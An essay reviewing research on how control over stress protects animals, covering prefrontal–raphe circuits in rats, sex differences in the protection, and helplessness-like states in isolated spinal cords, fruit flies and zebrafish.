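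Escapable and yoked shock differ in more than contingency. Unlike a yoked rat, a rat that ends its own shocks can predict when each one will stop, and relief follows its wheel turns much more often. A brain region that responded to predictability, or to relief coming soon after a turn, could distinguish the two conditions without comparing probabilities.

A stricter experiment would keep the pairing of turns with relief constant and vary how often shock stops without a turn. Suppose shock stops within a few seconds of 90 percent of turns. If it stops only 10 percent of the time when the rat does not turn the wheel, the contingency is 0.8. If it also stops 90 percent of the time without a turn, the contingency is zero. Cells that receive the result of a contingency computation should be less active in the second case, while cells that respond to turns followed by relief should not.

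How the loop connects to the raphe-projecting cells is also partly conjecture. Baratta and colleagues found that different prelimbic cells project to the striatum and to the raphe nucleus, although the two sets are intermixed in the same layer of the cortex. Whatever the loop computes must therefore still reach the raphe-projecting cells. Single neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus connect with very many prelimbic cells in that layer, so they could supply both sets.

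Researchers tested this link by giving neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus an artificial receptor and activating them with a drug that acts on it. The treatment produced Fos in the prelimbic cells that project to the raphe nucleus, so the thalamus can activate these output cells. But the experiment does not show what information the thalamus sends when a rat turns a wheel, and a general signal to pay attention could use the same connection.

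### Control or effort?

Optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off, can target the pathway more precisely than drugs. In *A prefrontal cortex–brainstem neuronal projection that controls response to behavioural challenge*, Warden, Selimbeyoglu and colleagues (2012) used optogenetics in the forced swim test, in which a rat alternates between swimming and floating in a tank of water. A magnet on the rat's hind paw and a coil around the tank recorded each kick. The team made different neurons sensitive to light and switched the light on for two minutes at a time.

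| What the light activated | Rats with the light-sensitive gene | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons throughout the medial prefrontal cortex | 10 | No detectable change in kicking |
| Prefrontal fibres in the dorsal raphe nucleus | 16 | More kicking, but no more movement on dry ground |
| Neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus itself | 8 | More kicking and more movement on dry ground |
| Prefrontal fibres in the lateral habenula | 5 | Less kicking |

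Activating the prefrontal fibres in the raphe nucleus made rats more active, as Maier's account predicts. Drugs that blocked glutamate receptors in the nucleus prevented this, so the effect depended on signals there and not on branches of the same fibres elsewhere. Inhibiting the fibres made rats swim less.

The habenula result fits too, because Dolzani and colleagues found that the habenula helps to excite the raphe serotonin neurons during shock. Prefrontal signals that excite the habenula could therefore promote passivity. If some prefrontal cells encourage action and others discourage it, activating all of them at once may have no net effect, which would explain the first row of the table. It would not explain why activating the region with a drug protected rats in the 2008 experiment. The drug may have acted more on different cells, and that experiment tested escape later, while Warden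 and colleagues measured swimming during the stimulation.

The effect of activating the raphe nucleus directly is harder to explain. In Maier's laboratory, exciting the nucleus with a drug made unshocked rats passive and fearful, but in Warden's experiment, exciting it with light made rats kick more. The light acted on GABA neurons as well as serotonin neurons, so its net effect on serotonin is uncertain. It also made the rats move more on dry ground, so they may have kicked more only because they were moving more in general. And two minutes of light may be too short to desensitise the autoreceptors, which Maier and Seligman think causes passivity the next day.

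Warden and colleagues also recorded from 160 prefrontal neurons in 11 rats. Twenty-three of the neurons were active while a rat sat still in its cage but fired less when it floated motionless in the tank. The rat was still in both places, so movement alone does not explain the difference. Across the recordings, prefrontal firing tended to rise just before a rat started swimming.

This suggests another interpretation of the experiments on control. The rats could not escape the tank by swimming, so the prefrontal neurons were not responding to successful escape. They may have been involved in deciding to make an effort. Rats that can end a shock have reason to keep trying, while yoked animals tend to give up, as the yoked dogs did in 1967 when they stopped pressing their panels. The raphe-projecting cells could be more active under escapable shock because the rats keep trying, rather than because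 they detect control.

The striatum experiment counts against effort as the whole explanation. Rats with blocked NMDA receptors in the dorsomedial striatum turned the wheel normally but lost their protection, so even successfully turning the wheel was not enough to protect them. However, an effort signal might itself pass through the dorsomedial striatum. A better test would make yoked rats work as hard as their partners, perhaps by rewarding them with food for turning a wheel that had no effect on the shock.

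### When the same pathway increases avoidance

Challis and colleagues found the opposite behavioural result when they manipulated what appears to be the same pathway. They used social defeat, in which a larger, aggressive mouse attacks the subject. On each of ten consecutive days, the mouse spent five minutes with a new aggressor, then 20 minutes beside it behind a perforated partition. During those 20 minutes, the team used light to activate or inhibit the prefrontal fibres in the raphe nucleus. On the eleventh day, they measured how long the mouse spent near an unfamiliar aggressor held in a mesh cage.

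Mice whose fibres had been activated avoided the aggressor more, and mice whose fibres had been inhibited avoided it less. If this pathway simply protected animals from stress, activating it should have reduced avoidance. The team had placed the light-sensitive gene in the prelimbic area, so an obviously different cortical target does not explain the conflict.

The state of the serotonin neurons may explain part of the difference. In earlier work from the same laboratory, mice that became avoidant after repeated defeat had unusually active GABA neurons and serotonin neurons that were unusually hard to excite. Rats' serotonin neurons instead react too strongly after inescapable shock. Exciting the GABA neurons could therefore help the rats but make the mice worse.

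That explanation raises the question of why the two kinds of stress would leave serotonin neurons in opposite states. Baratta and colleagues report that defeat in rats raises raphe serotonin much as inescapable shock does, so social stress in general can't explain the difference. In *Activity of a vmPFC-DRN Pathway Corresponds With Resistance to Acute Social Defeat*, Grizzell, Clarity and colleagues (2020) link activity in the prefrontal pathway to hamsters' resistance to a single bout of defeat. They also cite evidence that dominant hamsters, which normally resist such stress, become vulnerable when a drug inhibits the prefrontal cortex. Ten days of defeat may have effects that one session does not, though species could matter as well.

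Timing is another possible explanation. In the experiments on control, the prefrontal cortex was active during the shocks. Challis and colleagues activated the pathway after each attack, when the mouse could see and smell the aggressor but was out of its reach. The stimulation may have strengthened what the mouse learned about the aggressor. Keeping away from an animal that might attack may also be a sensible precaution, unlike failing to escape a shock, so more avoidance need not mean more passivity.

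The rate of stimulation could matter too. In *Differential Modulation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Activity in Rat Brain*, López-Terrones, Paz and colleagues (2023) stimulated the prefrontal cortex in anaesthetised rats while recording from 101 serotonin neurons. At about one electrical pulse a second, 48 percent of the neurons tested with prelimbic stimulation showed only inhibition, as did 53 percent of those tested with infralimbic stimulation. Smaller numbers were excited, or showed both excitation and inhibition.

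Faster stimulation increased serotonin release. During prelimbic stimulation at ten pulses a second, serotonin in the raphe nucleus rose to 183 percent of its starting level, and an hour after the whole series of stimulations ended, it was at 242 percent. Activating only the excitatory prelimbic neurons with light also raised serotonin, but by less. So prefrontal activity does not always reduce serotonin. Fos cannot show how fast the raphe-projecting cells fire while a rat turns a wheel.

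Challis and colleagues used 25 pulses a second, so their stimulation might have raised serotonin instead of lowering it. But they found Fos in few serotonin neurons at that rate, which counts against this explanation. The results may differ because the teams stimulated different places. López-Terrones and colleagues activated cells in the cortex, whose signals could also reach the raphe nucleus through the habenula, while Challis and colleagues activated only the fibres within the nucleus. Comparing both methods in awake rats during escapable and inescapable shock would help to explain the discrepancy.

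### A prefrontal route that amplifies stress

In *Top-down medial prefrontal cortex-to-hypothalamic paraventricular nucleus circuit regulates social avoidance*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe another prefrontal output that makes stress worse. In male mice, cells in the prelimbic and infralimbic areas connect directly with neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus, where the hormonal response to stress begins. The team used a virus that passes from prefrontal cells to their targets, and it installed an artificial receptor only in the hypothalamic neurons that receive this input. A drug could then activate or inhibit those neurons.

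Activating these neurons before social defeat made mice avoid an aggressor more a day later, and the difference was still present after 30 days. Activation also increased freezing after shock conditioning and raised the stress hormone corticosterone in mice that received foot shocks, but not in unstressed mice. Inhibiting the neurons reduced avoidance after defeat but did not change conditioned fear or the corticosterone response to shock. The pathway can therefore amplify the hormonal response to shock but is not needed for an ordinary one.

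The drug acted directly on the hypothalamic neurons, so these experiments show what the neurons do when driven, but not how often the cortex drives them. The evidence from recordings is mixed. The prefrontal cells became less active during a mouse's first attack, when the hypothalamic neurons were already responding, and more active during later attacks.

The finding is consistent with the experiments on control, but it rules out the idea that prefrontal activity protects against stress in general. It may also help explain why control protects rats from passivity without reducing their hormonal response. If control acts through the prefrontal fibres that reach the raphe nucleus but not those that reach the hypothalamus, a rat could have a full hormonal response to the shocks and still escape normally the next day. Wang and colleagues did not compare escapable with inescapable stress, so whether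 control affects the hypothalamic route remains untested.

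## Why does control protect later, and when does it fail to?

A rat that has been able to end a series of shocks copes better with later shocks that it cannot end. This protection, which Seligman and Maier called immunization, needs its own explanation because the prefrontal cortex has no control to detect during the later shocks. Control does not protect female rats, either at the time or afterwards, even though they learn to end the shocks as well as males do.

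### How far the protection reaches

The protection carries over to new places and to other kinds of stress. Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats controlled shocks a week before social defeat. The two procedures took place on different floors with different experimenters, so the rats had few cues to connect them. Earlier control prevented both the rise in raphe serotonin and the poor escape that normally follow defeat.

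In another experiment, rats controlled shocks in adolescence, at 35 days of age. Inescapable shock 56 days later, when they were adults, did not have its usual effects. The benefit of control can therefore last much longer than the harm it prevents, which usually fades within days.

Earlier stress alone does not explain immunization in rats. In the main experiment on its mechanism, rats that had received inescapable shock a week earlier gained no protection, and if anything they escaped worse than rats first shocked on the later day. Kalisch, Russo and Müller (2024), in *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, do describe a benefit of earlier stress in people, called stress inoculation, in which those who have faced moderate adversity cope better later than those who have faced little or none.

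### What the first experience changes

That experiment (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006, *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*) followed male rats over nine days. On day 1, each rat received escapable shock, yoked inescapable shock or no shock. On day 8, they received 100 inescapable shocks in a different apparatus, a narrow plastic tube. On day 9, they had to cross a shuttle box and come back to escape shock.

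In separate groups, the team measured serotonin in the raphe nucleus during the shocks on day 8. It rose steeply and stayed high in rats that had received inescapable shock or no shock on day 1. In rats that had controlled their earlier shocks, it rose only about as much as it normally does in rats that can end the shocks, even though these rats could not end the shocks on day 8.

The team then injected drugs into the medial prefrontal cortex at different stages. Some rats received muscimol, which silences the region, and others received anisomycin, which blocks the production of proteins that neurons usually need for lasting changes.

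| When the rats received the drug | Muscimol | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Before escapable shock (day 1) | Protection lost | Protection lost |
| Just after escapable shock (day 1) | Protection kept | Protection weakened |
| Before inescapable shock (day 8) | Protection lost | Protection kept |
| Before the escape test (day 9) | Protection kept | Not tested |

The muscimol results show that the cortex has to be active on both shock days but not during the escape test, presumably because whether the raphe neurons become oversensitive has been determined by then. Anisomycin removed the protection only when the rats received it around the time of the first shocks, which suggests that the cortex stores something then and uses it a week later.

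Besides blocking protein production, anisomycin has effects that depress neural activity. But if it had worked by silencing the cortex, it should also have removed the protection on day 8, as muscimol did. Neither drug stopped the rats from learning to turn the wheel.

Other experiments give some idea of what the cortex stores. *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase in the prefrontal cortex* reports that drugs injected into the prelimbic cortex before escapable shock prevented immunization if they blocked either NMDA receptors or the activation of the enzyme ERK. Escapable shock also makes output neurons in the deep layers of the prelimbic cortex more excitable.

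The most direct evidence comes from the prefrontal cells that project to the raphe nucleus. Inescapable shock does not normally activate these cells much, but it did in rats that had been able to end shocks a week earlier. Baratta and colleagues conclude that control strengthens this pathway, so that later shocks activate it even when the animal cannot end them. The location of the change is less certain than its effect, because perhaps only 5 percent of the output neurons in the relevant layer project to the raphe nucleus, and the drugs also acted on neighbouring neurons.

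### A memory of control, or a stronger pathway?

Amat and colleagues suggested that an immunized rat remembers that it could end shocks before and overestimates its control over the new ones, something like an "illusion of control". A simpler possibility is that the first experience links the pathway to shock itself, so any later shock activates it, whatever the rat expects.

Another experiment favours the simpler explanation. Activating the prefrontal cortex with a drug during inescapable shock immunized rats against later inescapable shock, even though they had no experience of control to remember. Activating it without shock did not immunize them. So the cortex had to be active while a stressor was present, but the rat did not have to control the stressor. The drug might still have given the rats a false impression of control, but nobody measured this.

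The behaviour of immunized animals does not settle whether an expectation of control or a quieter raphe nucleus protects them. In a 1967 experiment, dogs with earlier experience of control pressed their useless panels more during inescapable shock than dogs without any earlier shock. They may have expected the panel to work, but an animal with a quieter raphe nucleus should also stay more active, whatever it expects.

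Ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves depression, complicates the claim that a stressor must be present. Baratta and colleagues report that it activates the prelimbic cells that project to the raphe nucleus and produces lasting changes in that pathway. A single dose protected rats against inescapable shock a month later. If ketamine can do this without a stressor, shock is not the only way to change the pathway. This protection is puzzling because ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, and blocking them in the prelimbic cortex prevents immunization. The explanation may be that ketamine's net effect is to excite the output cells.

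### The contest for the warm spot

Control can also make rats more persistent in situations that involve no shock. In *Prior experience with behavioral control over stress facilitates social dominance*, Coleman, Costanza-Chavez and colleagues (2023) put three male rats in a cage with a floor at 0°C. One corner had a heated spot at about 35°C, just large enough for one adult rat. A week earlier, one rat had received escapable shock, another yoked inescapable shock, and the third had stayed in its home cage.

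In 11 such contests of 20 minutes each, the rats that had controlled shock held the spot longer than the yoked or unshocked rats. Those two groups did not differ, so control had made rats better at holding the spot rather than merely preventing harm from shock. The rats' shares of the occupied time add up to 100 percent within each contest, but the analysis treated them as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, the team found the same advantage in another 11 contests, in which all the rats had received inactive injections.

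The advantage depended on the prelimbic cortex. When the team silenced it with a drug during escapable shock, the rats turned the wheel just as well but had no advantage a week later. Without shock, the drug did not affect later contests.

Rats that had controlled shock pushed back or held their ground more often when another rat tried to displace them, but they did not start more pushing. This looks like persistence in keeping something useful, and it does not show that control makes rats want to dominate others. Coleman and colleagues tested strangers competing for warmth, and did not test whether the rats sought rank or tried to direct other animals. The advantage was gone in a separate group tested after 30 days, so it faded sooner than the protection that lasted from adolescence into adulthood.

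To test whether winning also protects against the effects of shock, the team gave inescapable shock to rats that had ranked first in at least four of five daily contests. Their raphe serotonin rose only briefly. Shocked rats usually avoid a juvenile rat the next day, but these rats did not. Rats that had spent as much time on the warm spot and the cold floor without having to compete were not protected. Coleman and colleagues conclude that winning and control over stress are interchangeable.

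That conclusion is too strong, because the team did not choose at random which rats would win, and those that kept winning may have been more resilient to begin with. *Individual history of winning and hierarchy landscape influence stress susceptibility in mice* reports that low-ranking mice remained just as vulnerable to stress after regrouping had made them dominant, which makes this a serious concern. High rank does not always help, either. *Social hierarchy shapes behavioral and transcriptional responses to chronic stress and ketamine* reports that dominance worsened the effects of chronic stress in male mice. A stricter experiment would pick the winners at random, for instance by giving some rats weaker opponents.

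Coleman and colleagues did randomly assign the treatment that winners of a first contest received before the second. They either silenced the prelimbic cortex, blocked NMDA receptors in the dorsomedial striatum or gave an inactive injection. Winners given either drug treatment did worse, and they did not recover in later contests without the drug. The regions required for control to protect are therefore also required to keep winning, though they may contribute to each effect in different ways.

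### Why female rats gain no protection

When Baratta's laboratory switched from males to females, the females that could end the shocks became as fearful, socially avoidant and poor at escaping as their yoked partners. Control did not limit serotonin in the raphe nucleus or selectively activate the prelimbic cells that project there. It also did not immunize the females against later shock or give them an advantage in 14 warm-spot contests.

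The females had learned the task. In a comparison of 8 males and 15 females, both sexes ended the shocks about equally fast and reached similar wheel-turning requirements.

The original theory of helplessness has trouble explaining these results. A female that has repeatedly ended shocks by turning a wheel has had no chance to learn that nothing works, but she becomes helpless anyway. Defenders of the theory could reply that she never noticed her control, but the theory requires her to have learned that she had none, which is different from failing to notice it. The revised theory explains the results more easily, because it holds that prolonged shock produces passivity, and in females nothing suppresses it.

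To explain why control does not suppress it, McNulty, Baratta and others in the laboratory examined which system females used to learn the task. Baratta and colleagues report that escapable shock in females mainly activated the dorsolateral striatum, part of the habit system, the reverse of the pattern in males. When the team inactivated the habit system, the females had to learn through the goal-directed system, and control then protected them.

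The team suspected that dopamine caused the sex difference. High levels of dopamine and noradrenaline in the prefrontal cortex can impair its functions and strengthen habits. Noradrenaline in the prelimbic cortex stayed high in both sexes throughout escapable shock, so it was unlikely to explain the difference. Dopamine rose only briefly in males, but in females it stayed high throughout the session and afterwards.

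McNulty's team then blocked D1 dopamine receptors in the females' prelimbic cortex before escapable shock. Activity shifted from the habit system towards the goal-directed one, and control now protected the females. Because two interventions in different parts of the brain restored the protection, female rats probably have the necessary circuit.

The evidence that the females were acting out of habit is less direct, because it comes from which brain regions were active and what happened when the researchers interfered with those regions. A more direct test would be to disconnect the wheel and compare how soon each sex stopped turning it.

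The striatum may also not divide neatly into a goal-directed part and a habit part. Giovanniello and Wassum (2025) found two pathways from the amygdala to the dorsomedial striatum in mice. The pathway from the basolateral amygdala supports learning about actions and their outcomes, while the one from the central amygdala promotes habits. Activity in the dorsomedial striatum therefore does not prove that an animal is using the goal-directed system.

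Their experiments also suggest that the female rats' reliance on habit is not unique to females. In a study of male and female mice, chronic stress weakened the pathway that supports learning about outcomes and promoted habits. If the revised theory is right, control should also fail to protect males that have been stressed long enough to rely on habit.

*Acute Stress before Instrumental Conditioning Promotes Habit Expression in Female Rats*, Dougherty's thesis from another university, reports that short-lived stress before training can have a similar effect. In the wheel task the stress comes during training, so the shocks themselves may push females towards habit while they learn to end the shocks.

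### What control does to females' stress hormones

Control does not protect female rats from passivity, but it affects their bodies. In *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, Levy, Frank and colleagues (2026) measured the stress hormone corticosterone in both sexes. They divided 24 males and 24 females into equal groups that received escapable shock, yoked inescapable shock or no shock. They took blood before the session, straight after it and four hours later. A week later, all the rats received 100 inescapable shocks in a different apparatus, and the team took blood at the same three points.

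The table gives average corticosterone straight after each session, in micrograms per decilitre of blood.

| Treatment in the first session | Males, first session | Females, first session | Males, second session | Females, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | 42.3 | 49.1 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Inescapable shock | 41.2 | 64.5 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| No shock | 1.2 | 3.7 | 28.3 | 33.8 |

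In the first session, control made no difference to the males' hormone levels, as in earlier studies. In females, inescapable shock raised corticosterone more than escapable shock did, and the difference remained four hours later. Control therefore reduced the hormonal response only in females, even though it protects only males from passivity.

The equal hormone responses in males have served as evidence that control does not simply make shock milder, and so as evidence against Russell Church's objection. In females, the yoked animals had the larger hormone response, so the hormone data do not help rule out the possibility that their shock was harsher.

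The second session gives weaker evidence of a difference between the sexes. Males with earlier inescapable shock had a larger hormonal response than other males, and earlier control prevented this increase. Earlier treatment had no statistically significant effect among females, but the gap between those with earlier escapable and inescapable shock was about 12 micrograms, compared with 9 in males. The females varied more, and a direct test found no significant difference between the sexes in the effect of earlier treatment. Females may show the same pattern as males, and the sample may have been too small and variable to reveal it.

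Levy and colleagues also measured corticosterone in brain tissue from other females (five to eight per group). Shock raised it in the prefrontal cortex, both parts of the dorsal striatum, and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain source of dopamine. Control made no detectable difference in any of these regions. In the laboratory's earlier work with males, control had lowered corticosterone in the prefrontal cortex but not in the blood.

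An enzyme that produces active corticosterone within tissue may explain part of the mismatch. In males, control had prevented shock from increasing this enzyme in the prefrontal cortex. In females, enzyme levels were higher after escapable than after inescapable shock, which could have kept the hormone high in the cortex even though its level in the blood was lower. The behavioural results in both sexes match the prefrontal levels better than the blood levels. This is only a correlation, and the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect of control in the females' brains.

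Researchers do not know why control lowers the hormone in females' blood. Levy and colleagues speculate that acting out of habit is itself calming, perhaps because it makes events more predictable. Predictability could have this effect even if the rat never computes a contingency. The team did not track the females' reproductive cycle, which can also strongly affect this hormone.

### One apparatus and mostly one sex

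The evidence for the full chain, from the goal-directed system through the prelimbic cortex to the raphe nucleus, comes mainly from experiments in which male laboratory rats turn a wheel to end shocks to the tail. One group of researchers ran most of these experiments. They use shock because it starts and stops quickly, so both rats in a pair can receive the same amount, which is hard to arrange with defeat, crowding or isolation. As a result, they have seldom tested control over any other stressor.

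Earlier control over shock also protects male rats against a different stressor, social defeat. Control over other stressors may not protect as broadly. Kalisch and colleagues warn that a mechanism of resilience may work only for certain stressors, certain harms or certain populations. The results in females are an example of a difference between populations, even within a single strain of rat.

Some of the failure in females may come from the task, and Baratta and colleagues point to the schedule on which actions are rewarded. Ratio schedules reward an animal after a certain number of responses, so working faster brings more reward, and behaviour tends to stay goal-directed. Interval schedules reward a response only after some time has passed, so working faster brings little more, and they tend to promote habit. Female rats working for sugar on an interval schedule form habits sooner than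 males do.

Baratta and colleagues call the wheel task "interval-like", although a rat ends each shock by completing a set amount of turning, as on a ratio schedule. The apparatus raises the requirement by a quarter turn, up to four full turns, whenever the rat finishes in under five seconds, and lowers it when the rat is slower. This keeps most shocks between three and five seconds long. If a rat speeds up, it soon has to do more work for about the same relief, so its effort and relief are only loosely related, much as they would be on an interval schedule.

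If the requirement stayed fixed, faster turning would shorten the shocks throughout the session. If females then learned through the goal-directed system and gained protection, the sex difference would depend partly on the apparatus. If they did not, prolonged dopamine during shock would be the likelier cause. The yoked partners would need to receive the same shorter shocks, and males should do the task too, because a brief session might protect both sexes simply by being milder.

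## Can nervous systems without a prefrontal cortex detect control?

An isolated rat spinal cord, a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish respond differently when an event depends on their own movements than when it does not. Sensitivity to control therefore does not require the prelimbic circuit. But each of these systems may rely on a cue simpler than contingency, such as the position of a leg when a shock begins. The zebrafish become passive when their actions fail, much as the original theory supposed that dogs did, so they also bear on the dispute between the two theories.

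### A spinal cord cut off from the brain

In *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) review their laboratory's experiments on rats whose spinal cords they had cut above the part that controls the hind legs. The rats felt no pain from their legs, but their leg reflexes still worked. Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. For rats with control, a shock to a muscle in one leg began whenever the leg drooped far enough for a wire on the paw to touch salt water. The shock made the leg flex, which lifted the wire out and ended the shock. Yoked rats received the same shocks regardless of their own leg position.

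Earlier researchers had reported differences between such groups, but Russell Church, the critic of yoked comparisons, and a colleague showed that the differences could arise without learning. Imagine two mechanical legs that droop at varying speeds and lift when they receive a shock. The leg with control lifts as soon as it touches the water. If the yoked leg touches first, it stays there until its partner's leg also sinks, so it spends longer in the water. Grau's team therefore measured the average length of a flexion in each minute:

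flexion duration = (60 s − time in the water) / (number of flexions + 1)

If a leg spends 10 seconds of a minute in the water and flexes 24 times, its flexion duration is scored as the 50 seconds out of the water divided by the number of flexions plus one, or 50 / 25 = 2 seconds. A mechanical leg with control would flex more often than its yoked partner, so its flexions should be shorter, if anything. In the experiment, flexions grew longer over 30 minutes in the rats with control but not in the yoked rats.

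The team then let all the rats control the shocks. Rats with no earlier shock learned to keep the leg up, and rats with earlier control learned somewhat faster. The yoked rats failed to learn, although their legs flexed more often than the other rats' legs did. In later experiments, about 180 brief uncontrollable shocks over six minutes prevented this learning for up to 48 hours, even when the shocks went to the tail. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* cites work in which uncontrollable shock impaired the recovery of walking for more than six weeks in rats with bruised spinal cords.

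In the original theory of helplessness, poor learning after inescapable shock was a sign that the animal expected its actions to fail. But an isolated spinal cord shows a similar deficit, and it presumably has no such expectation. Poor learning alone is therefore weak evidence of that expectation, even in whole animals.

Control also protects the spinal cord. After 30 minutes of controllable shock to one leg, uncontrollable tail shock no longer impaired learning in the other leg. This benefit seems to depend on BDNF, a protein that helps neurons change their connections. Compared with no shock, controllable shock raised the activity of the BDNF gene and uncontrollable shock lowered it. A drug that blocked BDNF did not noticeably impair initial learning, but it stopped trained rats from later mastering a harder version of the task, which they could otherwise do. Similarly, male rats with a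 silenced prefrontal cortex still learn to turn the wheel but gain no protection.

### What the spinal cord responds to

Grau's team found that delaying the start of each shock by 100 milliseconds disrupted learning, but delaying only its end had no effect. The cord was therefore learning from the shock that followed when the leg drooped, not from the relief when it rose. This makes the task a form of punishment, unlike the wheel task, in which a rat learns to end a shock that has already begun.

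Grau and colleagues propose that nerve signals about the leg's position become linked to the start of the shock. For a rat with control, shock always starts at about the same position, so the signals come to trigger a flexion as the leg approaches that position. For a yoked rat, shock starts at varying positions, so no such link can form.

By this account, it should not matter what moves the leg. If a machine lowered the leg and a shock began each time it reached a certain angle, the spinal cord should learn just as well, although the shock would depend on the machine, not the rat's behavior. Such a mechanism responds to a regularity that usually accompanies control and does not compare the probability of shock with and without an action.

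The deficit after uncontrollable shock must depend on the timing of the shocks as well as the lack of control. Continuous tail shock, which the rats could not control either, caused no deficit and even prevented intermittent shock from causing one.

In an intact rat, this spinal mechanism may have little influence. When Grau's laboratory gave rats intermittent shock before cutting the spinal cord, the shock did not impair later learning in the cord. Serotonin fibres descending from the brain had protected the cord, and cutting those fibres removed the protection. So serotonin protects the spinal cord, though it promotes passivity in the forebrain.

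### Flies that cannot stop the shock

In *Flies cope with uncontrollable stress by learned helplessness*, Yang and colleagues (2013) heated individual fruit flies whenever they stopped walking. These flies reliably started walking again to escape the heat. Other flies, which received heat pulses regardless of what they did, became less active, took longer to escape and temporarily learned less well.

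The same laboratory repeated the experiment with electric shock in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* (Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg, 2016). The team put each fly in a dark chamber 29 millimetres long. For 20 minutes, a fly with control received a shock whenever it rested for more than a second, and the shock ended when it walked. Its yoked partner received a shock at the same moments. The team tested 220 such pairs and 174 flies that received no shock.

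The yoked flies were less active than the others from the fifth minute on. In the ten minutes after the shocks stopped, they still walked less and more slowly, and they paused less often but for longer. Flies that had controlled the shock behaved like those that had received none. In another 58 pairs, the yoked flies at first failed to avoid the half of the chamber where they received shocks, but had begun to learn by the second round of training.

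Batsching and colleagues conclude that a fly monitors whether its escape response works, but their results have the same ambiguity as the original three-group experiment with dogs. Yoked flies sometimes received shocks while walking, whereas flies with control never did. Those shocks could have punished walking, so yoked flies could have learned to walk less without registering that their escape attempts were useless.

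The team noticed this problem and looked at cases where both flies were resting when a shock began. The yoked flies took longer to start walking, but flies punished for walking should also be slow to start, so the comparison does not separate the explanations. A better experiment would shock yoked flies only while they rested and keep each shock the same length, whatever the fly did. If these flies still became inactive, punishment of walking could not be the reason.

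When Batsching and colleagues let 102 yoked flies end their own shocks for a further 20 minutes, the flies recovered. At first they behaved like those that remained yoked, but by the end they walked about as much and as fast as flies that had always had control. The difference between flies with and without control was larger in females, for both heat and shock. In rats, control protects males but not females, so the sex difference seen in rats does not hold across species.

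### Fish whose swimming has no effect

Larval zebrafish swim in the direction that the scene around them moves, which helps them hold their position in flowing water. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, fixed fish in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. Sometimes each swim made the stripes drift backwards, as they would if the fish were moving forward. When swimming had no effect on the stripes, the fish swam harder for a while, often with violent struggles, then stopped for tens of seconds.

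In 2019 Mu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had found the cells that stop the swimming. Neurons in the hindbrain that release noradrenaline respond when a swim fails to move the scene. They activate astroglia, non-neuronal cells in which calcium builds up as failed swims accumulate. The glia then excite inhibitory neurons that suppress swimming.

Chen and colleagues found that the glia influence those neurons by releasing ATP, which enzymes outside the cells convert into adenosine. The adenosine then acts on receptors on neurons. Drugs that blocked different parts of this system affected the initial effort and the later passivity separately.

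| What the drug blocked | Initial increase in effort | Later passivity |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-1 noradrenaline receptors, which activate the glia | Unchanged | Reduced |
| Beta noradrenaline receptors | Much reduced | Reduced in some fish |
| Adenosine receptors (with caffeine) | Unchanged | Reduced |

When the glial response was blocked, fish kept swimming for longer, although swimming still achieved nothing. So in these fish, a failed action switches on a system that causes passivity. The original theory would predict this in a yoked animal, and the revised theory's default does not explain it. The stripes were not painful, and fish did not become passive in the same way while their swimming worked.

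It is less certain that the fish detect a lack of control rather than just a missing result. When swimming has no effect in this apparatus, the backward drift never occurs. A fish could stop because its swims go unrewarded, without comparing what happens when it swims with what happens when it does not. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing one fish a replay of the drifts that another fish's swimming had produced. The fish watching the replay would see plenty of backward motion, but none of it would depend on its own swimming.

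Chen and colleagues also exposed freely swimming fish to aversive ultraviolet light that they could not escape. The fish swam vigorously and then became passive, and they became passive sooner if the light also released extra ATP. The team interprets this passivity as a response to futility, but the experiment had no fish that could turn off the light, so prolonged exposure to something aversive explains it equally well.

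### Serotonin neurons that register whether swimming works

Maier and Seligman argued that the rat's dorsal raphe nucleus lacks the input to detect control. In larval zebrafish, the same nucleus receives information about both swimming and its results. *The Serotonergic System Tracks the Outcomes of Actions* (Kawashima, Zwart and colleagues, 2016) found that the nucleus's serotonin neurons respond when the fish's own swimming moves the scene, but only a little when the scene moves by itself. If each swim carries the fish further than usual, activity builds up in these neurons and the fish swims more gently for tens of seconds. Stimulating the nucleus in nine fish also weakened their swimming about three seconds later.

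Kawashima's team later recorded the serotonin neurons' voltage to learn how they select the relevant motion. Janelia's *New research provides insights into the inner workings of neuromodulation* (2025) describes the mechanism as a gate. While the fish swims, inhibition silences the neurons. When the swim ends, their voltage rebounds and visual signals can briefly make them fire, at a rate that depends on how fast the scene moves. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) reports that destroying the inhibitory neurons in the nucleus impaired the silencing and the rebound.

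This circuit weakens the argument that a nucleus as small as the raphe could not detect control. However, the circuit detects contiguity (motion closely following a swim), not contingency. If the scene happened to move just after every swim, the gate would pass those signals even if the scene moved just as often at other times.

The rat's raphe nucleus may not do the same, because a fish's raphe may have inputs that a rat's lacks. There is some evidence from mammals, though. *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex* reports that the activity of raphe fibres in the mouse cortex depends on how closely running and visual motion have recently matched. But the fibres could carry that information even if another region computed it.

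The direction of the serotonin signal also differs between species. In Kawashima's fish, serotonin rises when swimming works well, whereas in rats it stays high when nothing they do ends the shock. The review *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* describes an experiment by Andalman and colleagues in which raphe activity fell as juvenile zebrafish became passive under inescapable shocks. Inhibiting the serotonin neurons also slowed their swimming. However, *Serotonergic modulation of motor subspace dynamics drives a sleep-independent quiescent state* (Qi, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that activating these neurons made larvae stop moving. The age of the fish or the strength of the stimulation might explain the conflict, but the fish results so far do not support a single rule about serotonin and passivity.

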